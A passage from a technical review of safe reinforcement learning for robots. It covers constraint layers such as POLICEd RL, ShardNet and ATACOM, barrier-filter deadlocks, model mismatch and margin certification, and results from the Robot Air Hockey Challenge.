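Bouvier and colleagues place a buffer in front of a single linear limit and train the network so that, inside the buffer, the machine never moves closer to the limit. This avoids computing a safe set for the whole state space. The method needs only a simulator or the machine itself to try actions on, not the machine's equations.

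POLICEd RL makes the network linear inside the buffer so that this can be proved from a few test points. It adds a constant to each layer, computed so that no ReLU switches on or off there. If the machine also responds linearly, its speed toward the limit is a linear function of the state. Such a function is largest at a corner of the buffer, so checking the corners is enough.

Suppose the cart can move at up to 1 m/s and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The buffer must be at least 0.1 m wide, or the cart could cross it in one step. If the network commands no forward motion both at the wall and 0.1 m from it, it commands none anywhere between, and the cart cannot hit the wall. However, the cart also cannot move forward slowly inside the buffer, whereas the barrier condition would still allow 0.1 m/s at 0.05 m from the wall.

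Most machines do not respond exactly linearly. Bouvier and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the machine and a linear approximation by a number ε, and require the machine to move away from the limit at 2ε or faster at every corner. They estimate ε from random samples, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The guarantee also requires a machine without randomness, a relative degree of 1 and training that succeeds at every corner. The number of corners doubles with each added state variable, from 16 with four variables to about a million with 20.

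They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. While the pole's lean was between 0.1 and 0.2 rad, it was not allowed to increase. The POLICEd network met the corner condition and earned the maximum reward after 1,180 episodes. An ordinary network with the same penalties also earned the maximum reward but never met the condition across the whole buffer. The more natural limit, a lean of at most 0.2 rad, has relative degree 2 because the force on the cart directly changes the pole's angular speed, not its angle. The theorem doesn't cover this limit, although the POLICEd network broke it less often than the ordinary one.

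### Safe sets made of many pieces

The actions that keep a machine in an invariant set may form several separate pieces rather than one convex set, like the elbow's allowed ranges on either side of the gap from 60 to 80 degrees. ShardNet handles such sets if each piece has straight sides. It computes which actions lead back into the safe set from the current state, and a second network estimates which piece is nearest to the raw output. The layer then projects the output onto that piece. If the second network picks the wrong piece, the action is still safe but may be farther from the raw output than necessary.

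Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on double integrators, which are objects that move along a line and take acceleration commands, like the cart. In the first test, a network had to imitate a simple controller while staying in a safe set with two pieces. A network trained the ordinary way imitated the controller almost perfectly but left the set. Repairing that network after training made it safe but raised its error to 0.8, while ShardNet was safe from the start and reached an error of 0.3.

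In the other test, ReLU networks with 64 neurons represented the safe set. Chung and Kousik first had to correct these networks. An older repair method retrains a network whenever a rough check raises an alarm, so false alarms shrink the safe set. Chung and Kousik added an exact check of each alarm, which made the verified set three times as large. ShardNet then controlled the object for ten steps from 3,000 starting points in each set. Every run from the two verified sets was safe. From an unverified set, 0.67% of the runs broke a constraint, and 0.17% reached a state where the layer had no allowed action.

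The perfect result on verified sets follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the program matches the proof. The result on the unverified set is harder to judge because it covers only ten steps. If every ten steps carried the same independent risk of 0.67%, about half of runs would break a constraint within 1,000 steps. But the failures may depend on the starting point, in which case the risk would grow more slowly.

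A double integrator has two state variables and one command, and you can work out its safe set by hand, yet each learned set had between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that the verification methods scale poorly with dimension, and they have tested ShardNet only on small systems. The experiment shows that a network can train under a nonconvex invariance constraint without ever breaking it, but not that anyone could compute or verify the set needed for a robot arm.

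### Safe but stuck

An invariant set guarantees only that the machine stays inside it, so a controller can satisfy the condition forever without finishing its task. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks, and optimization programs with no solution, as open problems for barrier filters.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study how a safety filter can stop a controller from reaching a target it would always reach on its own. With the filter, the machine may come to rest in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away without limit.

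Suppose a robot has to drive to a point behind a round pillar with a radius of 1 m. When it reaches the near side, the target is 4 m straight ahead through the pillar's center. The controller commands a forward velocity of 0.1 m/s for each remaining meter, which is 0.4 m/s here. The filter removes this velocity because it points into the pillar. The command has no sideways component, so the robot stands still.

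Whether a small push frees the robot depends on how strongly the controller steers back toward the center line. If the robot is 0.1 m to one side, the curve of the pillar turns part of its forward motion into a sideways speed of about 0.04 m/s away from the line. A controller that steers back at 0.5 m/s per meter of offset adds 0.05 m/s toward the line, so the robot returns to where it was stuck. A controller that uses 0.1 m/s per meter adds only 0.01 m/s, so the robot slides around the pillar. Both controllers would reach the target if the pillar were not there.

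Chen, Mestres and colleagues address this problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. They simulate many runs with the filter in place and adjust the controller's gains, the rate α and the weights the filter uses to select among changes to a command. The adjustments lower a cost that grows with the distance from the target, both during the run and at its end. Each adjusted controller must also be one that would reach the target without the filter.

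They tried this on three planar tasks with a robot that takes velocity commands:

| Task | Resting points before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a disk | Two, one of which traps the robot | None observed |
| Avoid one round obstacle | One, which traps the robot | One, which a small push escapes |
| Avoid five ellipses inside a box | Four, three of which trap the robot | Some remain, all escapable |

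After tuning, every simulated run reached the target without leaving the safe set. With a single obstacle and a linear controller, tuning always leaves at least one resting point, so the best possible outcome is that a small push is enough to leave it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues prove that the controller without the filter stays stable throughout tuning, but they only observed the absence of traps from the starting points they simulated. So far they have applied the method only to linear controllers, not to neural networks.

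## Letting the network choose only among safe movements

Kiemel and Kröger let a network choose from a separate safe range for each joint, but many limits involve several commands at once. The height of a robot's hand above a table, for example, depends on every joint of the arm. ATACOM, short for Acting on the TAngent Space of the COnstraint Manifold, extends the idea to such limits. It gives the network a new set of actions that are all safe if certain assumptions hold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) derive the method, prove when it is safe and test it on a real robot.

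### From a limit to a surface

Their simplest example has one state variable s, which must not exceed 0, and a command that sets its velocity. It could describe a cart that drives toward a wall at position 0. The construction takes four steps:

1. Add a slack variable μ, which cannot be negative, and turn the inequality s ≤ 0 into the equation s + μ = 0. Here μ is simply the cart's distance from the wall.
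2. Form the set of all pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation. In this example it is a straight half-line. With more state variables it is usually a curved surface, called the constraint manifold. Every point on it belongs to a safe state, because s = −μ cannot be positive.
3. Give the slack an artificial command of its own, u_μ, and let μ change at the rate w(μ)·u_μ. The function w is zero at μ = 0 and grows with μ, so the slack shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never gets there.
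4. Find the directions along the surface. Since s + μ must stay constant, the cart's velocity plus w·u_μ must be zero. All solutions are multiples of (w, −1)/√(1 + w²), where the first entry is the velocity and the second the artificial command.

The network outputs a single number u, and the cart moves at u × w/√(1 + w²). One function that Liu and colleagues use is w(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1, where μ here is the distance to the wall in metres. With β = 4, an output of 1 m/s moves the cart at almost exactly 1 m/s when the wall is 1 m away, 0.77 m/s at 0.2 m, 0.44 m/s at 0.1 m and 0.04 m/s at 1 cm.

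With two commands, the surface has two directions at every point. Next to a flat wall, the layer slows the motion toward or away from the wall and leaves the motion along it unchanged. Near a round obstacle, the layer turns a constant command to drive straight ahead into a path that bends around the obstacle.

A larger β makes the layer intervene later, which leaves the network more freedom but requires a faster control loop. Liu and colleagues tried several values on a simulated robot that learned to drive around a fixed obstacle, with 25 training runs for each. The robot never hit the obstacle, even early in training. It failed to reach its target in time only with the most cautious setting.

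Different sets of directions along the surface could serve as the network's controls, and a poor choice can prevent learning. The original version of ATACOM used the equation s + μ²/2 = 0, which allows two values of the slack μ for the same state. At s = −0.5, μ can be 1 or −1, and the same network output moves the robot toward the limit in one case and away from it in the other. The slack is not an input to the network, so the network cannot adjust its output for the difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced this equation with one that allows only one slack value per state. The 2024 version also uses directions that vary smoothly from state to state and stay close to the machine's original commands.

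### The control law

For any number of limits, the layer computes:

(u_s, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu

Here u is the network's output, u_s is the command sent to the machine, and u_μ is the artificial commands for the slacks. The list c contains the left-hand side of every equation, such as s + μ, so it is zero on the surface. J gives how fast each entry of c responds to each command, J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and ψ is the rate at which c changes without any command. The columns of B are the directions along the surface, so JB is zero.

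The first term compensates for drift. If the wall moves toward the cart at 0.5 m/s, this term makes the cart back away at that speed when it is at the wall. With the wall 0.1 m away and β = 4, the term contributes 0.40 m/s. At 1 m it contributes almost nothing, because the gap can still shrink safely. If the wall moves away instead, the formula would make the cart follow it, so Liu and colleagues set the drift to zero whenever it increases the distance from a limit.

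The second term brings the machine back after an error. If a late command has carried the cart 0.1 m past the limit, c is 0.1, and with λ = 2 per second the cart returns at 0.2 m/s. The term is zero while the machine is on the surface.

The third term applies the network's choice. Because JB is zero, no value of u changes c, so a network with random weights is as safe as a trained one. Any standard trial-and-error learning method can train the network, since the constraint no longer appears in the learning problem.

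### What the proof assumes

If the machine starts on the surface, Liu and colleagues prove that it stays there under these conditions:

- The equations of motion are known and affine in the command, as for barrier functions. A robot with two driven wheels qualifies, although it cannot move sideways. Its velocity in any direction depends on its heading through a sine or cosine but is proportional to the commanded speed.
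- Every limit is a smooth function of the state, and at least one safe state exists.
- The limits that the machine has reached are independent, so there are never more of them than commands. A robot that moves in a plane with two commands can deal with two obstacles at once but not with three.
- Some command within the motors' range solves the equation. A cart that can reverse at only 0.3 m/s cannot escape a wall approaching at 0.5 m/s.

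A machine that starts slightly off the surface returns to it, except from certain points where the correction vanishes, such as the exact center of a round obstacle. With unknown disturbances, the proof only limits how large the violation can be. If disturbances can push the cart at up to 0.1 m/s, a λ of 10 per second limits the violation to 1 cm. The proof also assumes continuous time, while a real controller holds each command until the next step.

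When no admissible command exists, a quadratic program has no solution, but ATACOM still computes a command that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation. The robot therefore always receives a command, but the guarantee does not cover commands computed in this case.

### Commands that are accelerations

ATACOM does not work directly if the command is an acceleration. An acceleration doesn't change the cart's position immediately, so the entry of J that links the command to s + μ is zero. At the wall the slack's entry is zero as well, and no command can cancel the cart's remaining speed.

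The remedy is to include an extra derivative, as barrier functions also require. Liu and colleagues do this by combining each limit with its own rate of change. In the simplest case, this gives the cart the same speed limit as in the previous section, 0.4 m/s at 0.2 m from the wall with a rate of 2 per second.

A cart moving at exactly this speed must brake at 0.8 m/s² to keep obeying the limit. If its brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s², the last assumption fails even though the cart could still stop in time. Liu and colleagues say that designing limits that account for motor strength is an open problem.

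In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated three-joint arm to play air hockey by setting accelerations. When the limit did not describe an invariant set, ATACOM led to about as many violations as training without any safety layer.

### Moving obstacles

The layer needs each obstacle's velocity to compute the drift term. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters with a simulated robot that moved in two dimensions and had to reach a target among moving obstacles. A simple hand-written controller, not a network, steered the robot straight toward the target, and ATACOM corrected the commands.

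The layer received the obstacles' exact velocities, estimates based on successive noisy position measurements, or no velocities, in which case it treated every obstacle as stationary. The obstacles either circled in a fixed pattern or moved randomly. Their top speed was 50% (low), 100% (medium) or 150% (high) of the robot's. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the robot reached the target within the time limit without a collision.

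| Speed | Obstacles | Fixed: exact | Fixed: estimated | Fixed: none | Random: exact | Random: estimated | Random: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 87 |
| Low | 6 | 100 | 97 | 74 | 100 | 97 | 68 |
| Low | 10 | 100 | 93 | 55 | 100 | 93 | 51 |
| Medium | 2 | 100 | 95 | 87 | 100 | 97 | 86 |
| Medium | 6 | 100 | 87 | 53 | 99 | 92 | 63 |
| Medium | 10 | 90 | 64 | 34 | 98 | 83 | 45 |
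| High | 2 | 98 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 97 | 85 |
| High | 6 | 93 | 71 | 38 | 98 | 90 | 60 |
| High | 10 | 87 | 58 | 24 | 96 | 80 | 46 |

With ten obstacles moving at medium speed in a fixed pattern, the robot succeeded in 90% of runs with exact velocities, 64% with estimates and 34% with none. Failures included running out of time as well as collisions. Runs averaged 285, 508 and 716 steps respectively, with a limit of 1,000.

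Even exact velocities were not always enough, as expected from the assumptions. At high speed, the obstacles can outrun the robot, so no admissible command compensates for their motion. With ten obstacles at medium speed, several can close in at once and leave no safe action. ATACOM does not look ahead to avoid such situations, and the robot may also get trapped between obstacles. Liu and colleagues suggest using reachability analysis to design better limits. A trained network might do better than the hand-written controller by learning to avoid crowded areas.

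### Comparison with barrier filters

Liu and colleagues also compared ATACOM with filters that solve a quadratic program with barrier conditions. A simulated quadrotor, with 13 state variables and four commands, learned to follow a target along a figure eight without hitting the surrounding walls. ATACOM kept the quadrotor safer during training and was less sensitive to random disturbances.

The paper attributes the difference to timing. ATACOM changes the commands gradually as the quadrotor approaches a wall, while a barrier filter changes a command only when it would break the barrier condition. But a lower barrier rate also makes a filter intervene earlier, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

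ATACOM needs only matrix operations, not an optimization solver. On the quadrotor, this saved just 7 minutes of a five-hour training run, because the learning algorithm took up most of the time. The saving was far larger for the teams of simulated robots in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Training took 8 to 10 hours with an ATACOM layer and more than five days with a barrier filter on the same type of processor.

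### Learning on a real air hockey table

In the most demanding test, a KUKA iiwa arm had to hit a puck into a goal. The network chose joint velocities 50 times per second. ATACOM enforced 21 limits, which kept the joints within their ranges, the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and the elbow and wrist clear of the table.

Liu and colleagues first trained the network in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. With a correct model of the arm's top speed, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the control frequency was low and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. When the layer's model overstated the top speed, violations were generally more frequent because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe. Understating the speed generally reduced violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less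 often.

On the real table, the trained network's success rate fell to 12%. The arm still hit the puck fast, but small differences in its motion and in the puck's sliding sent the shots off target. The network then kept learning on the real robot for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each attempt.

| Controller | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
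| Network from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planning program | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Network after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

At first the network got worse, because its estimates of how well each action would turn out came from the simulator and were wrong for the real table. Liu and colleagues had used the first 100 episodes only to correct these estimates, but after 500 episodes the network still performed worse than at the start. It later improved and adapted to an uneven air flow that the planning program did not account for, which pushed the puck sideways on one half of the table.

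Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so the 71% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, far too small to explain the improvement. The largest violation during these evaluations was close to zero. Pham and colleagues had already used OptLayer to train a network from scratch on a real arm, but the task was to reach a fixed target, which requires neither high speed nor contact. The air hockey result shows that a network can keep learning on a real machine during fast contact with an object, when the limits are known and the arm follows velocity commands well.

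### Leaving safe actions alone

In the cart example, the method also slows movement away from the wall. At 0.1 m from the wall, an output of 1 m/s in either direction becomes 0.44 m/s. A robot near a limit can therefore move away only slowly, which impairs learning.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by making the layer apply only the limits that an action would bring closer, so the cart can back away at the full 1 m/s. In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, with 15 training runs each, networks learned faster than with the original layer and usually performed better in the end. Violations stayed close to zero, although the KUKA arm's faster movements caused some small ones because the model left out the motors' torques.

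Magliano and colleagues state that the change preserves the safety guarantee for a perfect model. Their argument assumes that the layer never reverses the direction of a command, but this can fail where two limits meet at a sharp corner. For example, a robot at position (y₁, y₂) might have reached both of the limits −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ ≤ 0. A commanded velocity of (−0.5, 1) moves away from the second limit, so the layer ignores that limit and corrects only for the first. The corrected velocity is (0.25, 0.25), which moves the robot past the second limit.

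### Teams of robots

Guo and colleagues give each robot in a team its own ATACOM layer, which treats the motion of the other robots as drift. The safe distance includes a braking distance that grows with the square of the closing speed. They prove that the whole team stays safe if every robot satisfies the assumptions. A network in a higher layer gives each robot a nearby waypoint at regular intervals.

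In one of six simulated tasks, only 32% of robots avoided all collisions when they headed straight for their goals. Adding the ATACOM layer raised this to 98%, but only 49% reached their goals safely, because many got stuck or took long detours. With the learned waypoints, 99.8% stayed safe and 87% succeeded. Across all six tasks, 98.6% to 99.9% of robots stayed safe. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, robots that see only part of their surroundings, and a cap on how many neighbors each layer considers, none of which the theorem covers.

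### Where the limits come from

ATACOM can also correct a network that was trained without it. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added it to π0, a large pretrained network that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. The network chose joint velocities for a real Franka arm 15 times per second, and ATACOM updated its correction 60 times per second. The arm had to pick up objects and put them in a box. Without ATACOM, it often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With ATACOM, every run was safe, the success rate was similar on average, and a successful run took 25 seconds instead of 23.

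The layer represented obstacles as boxes around objects in the camera images, and Tölle and colleagues drew these boxes themselves to make them reliable. The layer sets no limit for an object without a box, so the guarantee does not cover that object.

When an obstacle has an irregular shape, a network can estimate the distance to it, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used this approach for a person's body, whose shape changes with posture. With it, a real TIAGo++ robot carried a cup of water upright while avoiding a person who was looking at a phone and reaching across the table.

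Günster and colleagues go further and learn the limit itself. Their version estimates how much future violation to expect from each state and how uncertain that estimate is, and keeps the average of the worst cases below a threshold. In a simulated task where a mobile robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm, this method was safer and more successful than the other learning methods they tested. But the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn which states lead to violations, so training this way on a real robot remains difficult.

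## When the machine differs from its model

The proofs in the previous sections assume that the equations of motion describe the real machine exactly, but equations never do. The difference between the equations and the machine is called model mismatch. A layer or filter computes its corrections from the equations, so a command can satisfy a constraint in the calculation and still violate it on the machine.

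### Sources of mismatch

Some mismatch comes from the machine's body and surroundings. A car can brake at no more than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tires and road and g is 9.8 m/s². From 4 m/s, it needs 0.82 m to stop if μ is 1, but 1.17 m if μ is 0.7. Brakes also wear, and an arm that lifts a part of unknown weight slows down less than its model predicts. Even a new robot can differ from its data sheet. One humanoid's official weight was off by more than 8 kilograms.

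The machine also differs from its model in how commands get from the computer to the motors. As covered earlier, a real controller holds each command between steps. The motors receive commands late and follow them only approximately.

### Old measurements and late commands

Gao and colleagues distinguish latency, the time from a measurement to a finished result, from the age of the information when the motors act on it, which also includes any time the result spends waiting. If a network takes 30 milliseconds and its result waits another 10, the first action relies on information 40 milliseconds old. Some networks output a series of actions at once, which gives more actions per second but does not make the information behind them more recent. With ten actions at intervals of 20 milliseconds, the last one relies on information 220 milliseconds old, and an object moving at 1 m/s has traveled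 22 cm by then.

Average latency can also hide rare delays. A loop that runs 50 times per second and misses its deadline in 0.1% of steps is late about once every 20 seconds. A safety filter that shares a computer with the network may be late at the same moment, because the two compete for processing time and memory. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend an expiry time for each series of actions and a fallback for after the actions expire.

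A filter can allow for a known delay by predicting where the machine will be when the command takes effect. Suppose the cart from the earlier sections is 0.20 m from a wall, and its speed limit in m/s is twice its distance from the wall in metres. If commands take 0.1 seconds to arrive and those already sent move the cart toward the wall at 0.4 m/s, it will be 0.16 m away when the next one takes effect. The filter must therefore limit that command to 0.32 m/s instead of the 0.4 m/s allowed at the cart's current position.

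The filter cannot change commands already sent, so the proof in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) has to assume they are safe. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the proof still guarantees that the machine stays in the safe set. With larger errors, it guarantees only that the machine stays near the set.

### A margin for model errors

For a controller that acts in steps, the barrier condition limits how much of the barrier value h the machine may lose in one step. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write it as:

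predicted next h − c ≥ (1 − γ)h

Here γ is the share of h that the machine may lose, and c is the robust margin, an allowance for model error.

Let the cart's distance from the wall be h = 0.20 m, and let γ = 0.5. Without a margin, the filter allows any command that leaves a predicted distance of at least 0.10 m. If the predicted distance is exactly 0.10 m and the cart rolls 0.12 m farther than predicted, h would be −0.02 m, so the cart would hit the wall.

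With a margin of 0.12 m, the predicted distance must be at least 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 m. This is more than the current distance, so the cart must back away. As long as the error never exceeds 0.12 m, the true distance after each step is at least half the previous distance, so the cart never hits the wall.

The margin has to be large enough to cover the model's errors, but a larger margin restricts the cart more, even when the model is accurate. The cart has to retreat whenever it is closer to the wall than c/γ, or 0.24 m, so it cannot dock 0.15 m away. If there is a second wall behind the cart and the free space in front and behind totals less than 0.48 m, no command satisfies the conditions for both walls.

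### Certifying a margin from data

The worst error is usually unknown, so designers tend to choose a large margin. Trakas and colleagues (October 2026) let the controller start with a large margin and switch to a smaller one when measurements support it. After every step, the controller computes the barrier loss, the amount by which the true h fell short of its predicted value. It then updates a statistical test for each of several smaller margins.

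The test measures evidence against the hypothesis that, at every step, the loss has at least a 10% probability of exceeding the candidate margin. This evidence is expressed as an e-value, which starts at 1. In an example from the paper, each step multiplies the e-value by 1.05 if the loss stays within the margin and by 0.55 if it does not. The controller certifies the margin once the e-value reaches 20, which takes 62 consecutive steps within the margin. A single excess cancels the gain from about 12 such steps.

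If the true risk is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the probability that it ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however often the controller checks the result, so nobody has to fix the number of measurements in advance. It also holds when conditions change and when the controller's choices affect the data, as they do in a control loop.

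A certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some time during the test. The robot may have since moved to a place where the model is worse. The controller therefore adds a bound on how much the risk could have grown since then, based on changes in the state, the command and the disturbances. If the total exceeds a chosen limit, the controller uses another certificate or returns to the large margin.

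Both parts need knowledge that the data do not supply. The large margin must cover every possible error and still leave at least one allowed command at all times, and the bound on the risk's growth must be correct.

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs per setting:

| Margin | Average time to finish | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
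| No filter | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Filter without margin | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Certified margins | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Always the large margin | 54.4 s | 0% |

A step that breaks the condition does not necessarily cause a collision. The certified margins averaged about half the size of the large margin and removed roughly half of the delay it caused. This result used the tightest of four bounds on the growth of the risk. With the loosest bound, the controller used nearly the full margin and saved no time.

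An existing method that adjusts the margin to meet an average error rate was just as fast, and its robot broke the condition in 8.0% of steps. But its risk exceeded the chosen limit at some point in about two thirds of runs, while the certified margins kept it below the limit in every run.

### Statistical and hard assurances

A hard guarantee rules out every violation if its premises hold. The certificate in the maze test guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 80%, the risk of exceeding the margin is at most 30% at every step.

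Trakas and colleagues bound the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given time, and this bound grows as the small risks at each step add up. With the maze settings, it reaches 100% within five steps after the initial large-margin period ends. The true probability can be far lower, because exceeding the margin does not always take the robot out of the safe set, but the theorem does not show that it is.

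A stricter setting requires much more data. Suppose a controller runs 50 times per second for one minute, and the bound should be 10%, with half of that allotted to false certificates. The risk per step must then be below about 0.000017. Even under ideal conditions, the test would need about 175,000 steps without a single excess, which is almost an hour of driving.

### Relaxed constraints

Mismatch can also leave a filter with no allowed command. Suppose the cart from the previous section has to brake at 0.8 m/s², but its worn brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s². The filter's quadratic program has no solution if its model includes the wear; otherwise, the filter sends a command that the brakes cannot carry out.

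Relaxing the constraint keeps the program solvable. The relaxed program allows a violation of size s, called the slack, and adds a penalty of ρs² to the objective. With a brake limit of 0.5 m/s² and a large ρ, the solution is to brake at the limit, with a slack of 0.3. This is a sensible command, but nothing guarantees that the cart will stop in time.

Like the squared penalty on the elbow, this one leaves some violation even when the constraint could be fully met. If the required braking is 0.4 m/s² and the network commands no braking, the program brakes at 0.396 m/s² with ρ = 100 and at 0.2 m/s² with ρ = 1. A relaxed constraint is therefore a soft constraint, applied while the machine is running instead of during training.

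*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) relaxes only the constraints that come from a learned barrier function and keeps the limits on the motors' range and speed hard. It proves that the optimization program then always has a solution and that its commands never exceed those limits. The proof does not depend on how accurate the learned barrier is, so it does not guarantee that the car avoids obstacles.

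### Driving tests with reduced friction

In November 2026, Vamsi and colleagues published tests of this filter on a simulated model race car, which had to drive between obstacles on a track 50 m long and 4 m wide. One network had learned the car's motion and another the barrier function, which counted a state as safe only if some emergency maneuver could still avoid a collision.

At 4 m/s, with the friction used in training and a standard planner without a filter, the car hit something or left the track on 12 of 200 layouts. With the filter, it did so on none and reached the goal about as often. With a conventional barrier filter whose equations left out sliding tires and slow motors, the car hit something or left the track on 70 of the 200 layouts, so a filter with the wrong equations was much worse than none.

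They then lowered the friction of the simulated track without changing the networks, and repeated the test on 16 layouts:

| Friction (training: 1.0) | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Goal reached, planner alone | Goal reached, with filter | Steps with a relaxed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 1.4% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 1.0% |

At the original friction of 1.0, the filter relaxed a constraint in 0.16% of steps. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that the relaxation absorbs the model error, but the filter computes its constraints from the learned model, which still assumes a friction of 1.0. The car may therefore violate a constraint that is satisfied in the filter's calculation. The relaxation rate is also a poor measure of how wrong the model is, because it was slightly lower at a friction of 0.70 than at 0.85, even though the mismatch was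 larger at 0.70.

A built-in margin may explain part of the good result. One constraint keeps the sideways acceleration below 80% of what the tires can provide at a friction of 1.0. That limit is within the real grip at a friction of 0.85 but above it at 0.70, where the one unsafe run occurred. With only 16 layouts, even the difference between 7 and 1 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The filter failed at 6 m/s, even with the friction it was trained for. The front tires reached their grip limit, where the effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real car.

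*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports hardware tests of a different filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot played against a person in a game where the attacker had to reach a line before time ran out. All the networks had trained in simulators with randomly varied physics, a common way to prepare for mismatch. The network trained together with the filter was safe in 80% of trials as attacker and 90% as defender, while two of the other methods were safe in only 30% to 60% of trials as attacker. The unsafe trials are not necessarily due to mismatch between the robot and its model, because the opponent's moves are as hard to model as the robot's own motion.

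### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that compared many kinds of controllers under deliberate mismatch. Teams developed controllers for a seven-joint KUKA arm in an idealized simulator. The organizers then scored them in a modified simulator with an inaccurate arm model, noisy measurements, air currents that pushed the puck, and moments when the puck tracking failed. Teams could test in the modified simulator only once a day.

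The controllers had to obey 35 limits, 28 of them on the positions and speeds of the joints. The other seven kept the mallet inside the table's edges and within 2 cm of the right height, and kept the elbow and wrist at least 25 cm up. In each ten-second episode, a controller received 3 penalty points for breaking a mallet limit, 2 for breaking a joint position limit, 1 for breaking a joint speed limit, and 0.5 to 2 for taking longer than 20 milliseconds to compute a command.

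The organizers ran 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks: hitting the puck into the goal, stopping an incoming puck and moving the puck to a good position. They rated a controller deployable if it collected at most 500 penalty points per task. A controller could therefore break a mallet limit in one in six episodes and still be rated deployable.

| Controller | Method | Success score | Penalty points in worst task |
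|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimal control with some learned parts | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Trial and error, with safety in the reward | 66.2 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | Tuned rules and trial and error | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | Trial and error with a learned world model | 34.4 | 221 |
| Organizers' planner | Planning and optimization | 28.5 | 352.5 |
| Organizers' ATACOM | Trial and error with a constraint layer | 27.8 | 33 |

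The ATACOM controller, which used an early version of the method in the previous section, had by far the fewest penalty points in this group, but also the lowest success score. Another team had no penalty points and never hit the puck into the goal.

Liu and colleagues conclude that controllers trained with penalties can obey the limits in familiar situations but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Results could also be uneven across tasks. RL3_polimi, for example, collected only 1.5 points when defending but 920 when hitting. The organizers attribute its safety problems to rules that it had tuned by trial and error, which worked poorly under other conditions. Teams that used more engineered parts, such as formulas that convert mallet positions into joint angles, complied better. But there were few teams, and the best ones also had more experience with robots, so the competition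 cannot separate the effect of the method from that of experience.

In the tournament that followed, safety took priority over goals. Air-HocKIT outscored one opponent by 52 goals to 2 but lost the match because a programming error had led to 238.5 penalty points in 15 minutes. After the team corrected the error, it received at most 17 penalty points per match.

The organizers also tested each kind of mismatch separately. The inaccurate arm model hardly affected success, because a feedback controller corrected most of the resulting errors. Lost tracking and air currents reduced success much more. These tests measured only success, so an inaccurate arm model could still reduce safety.

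### From the simulator to the real table

The organizers ran the three best controllers on real arms, where all of them did considerably worse than in simulation. Measuring, then computing and executing a command, took about 40 milliseconds in total, a delay that was absent from their training. A mallet moving up or down at 0.5 m/s covers its whole 2 cm height tolerance in that time.

Even these controllers needed an additional safety layer. It checked each command for contact with the table's surface and edges, and for speeds and accelerations the arm could not reach. It also adjusted the joint angles to correct small errors in the mallet's height, but it could not correct large ones. Because commands could arrive late, each one included a plan to continue at constant speed for 80 milliseconds. The mallet had a foam core and was mounted on a gas spring to make damage from any remaining error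 less likely.

The controllers also needed manual tuning, and the organizers helped so much that they did not count the real games in the competition. The arms completed two full games with minor problems. When a mallet flipped over, for example, the safety layer lifted it and moved the arm back to its starting position.

Tölle and colleagues later used the same game to test Octo, a pretrained network that receives written instructions and an image of the goal. They trained it further on demonstrations by an expert controller that stayed within the limits. In simulation, Octo still violated the limits heavily on its own, but never with an ATACOM layer. It played worse on the real table because the table differed from the simulator, but the layer still enforced the limits.

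## Robots guided by camera images and language

The ATACOM layer could keep Octo within its limits because an air hockey table has a known size and does not move. In a kitchen, the obstacles are cups and bottles whose positions nobody has entered into the controller. A filter has to find them with cameras, so its proof depends on a learned program recognizing them in the images.

### From images to movements

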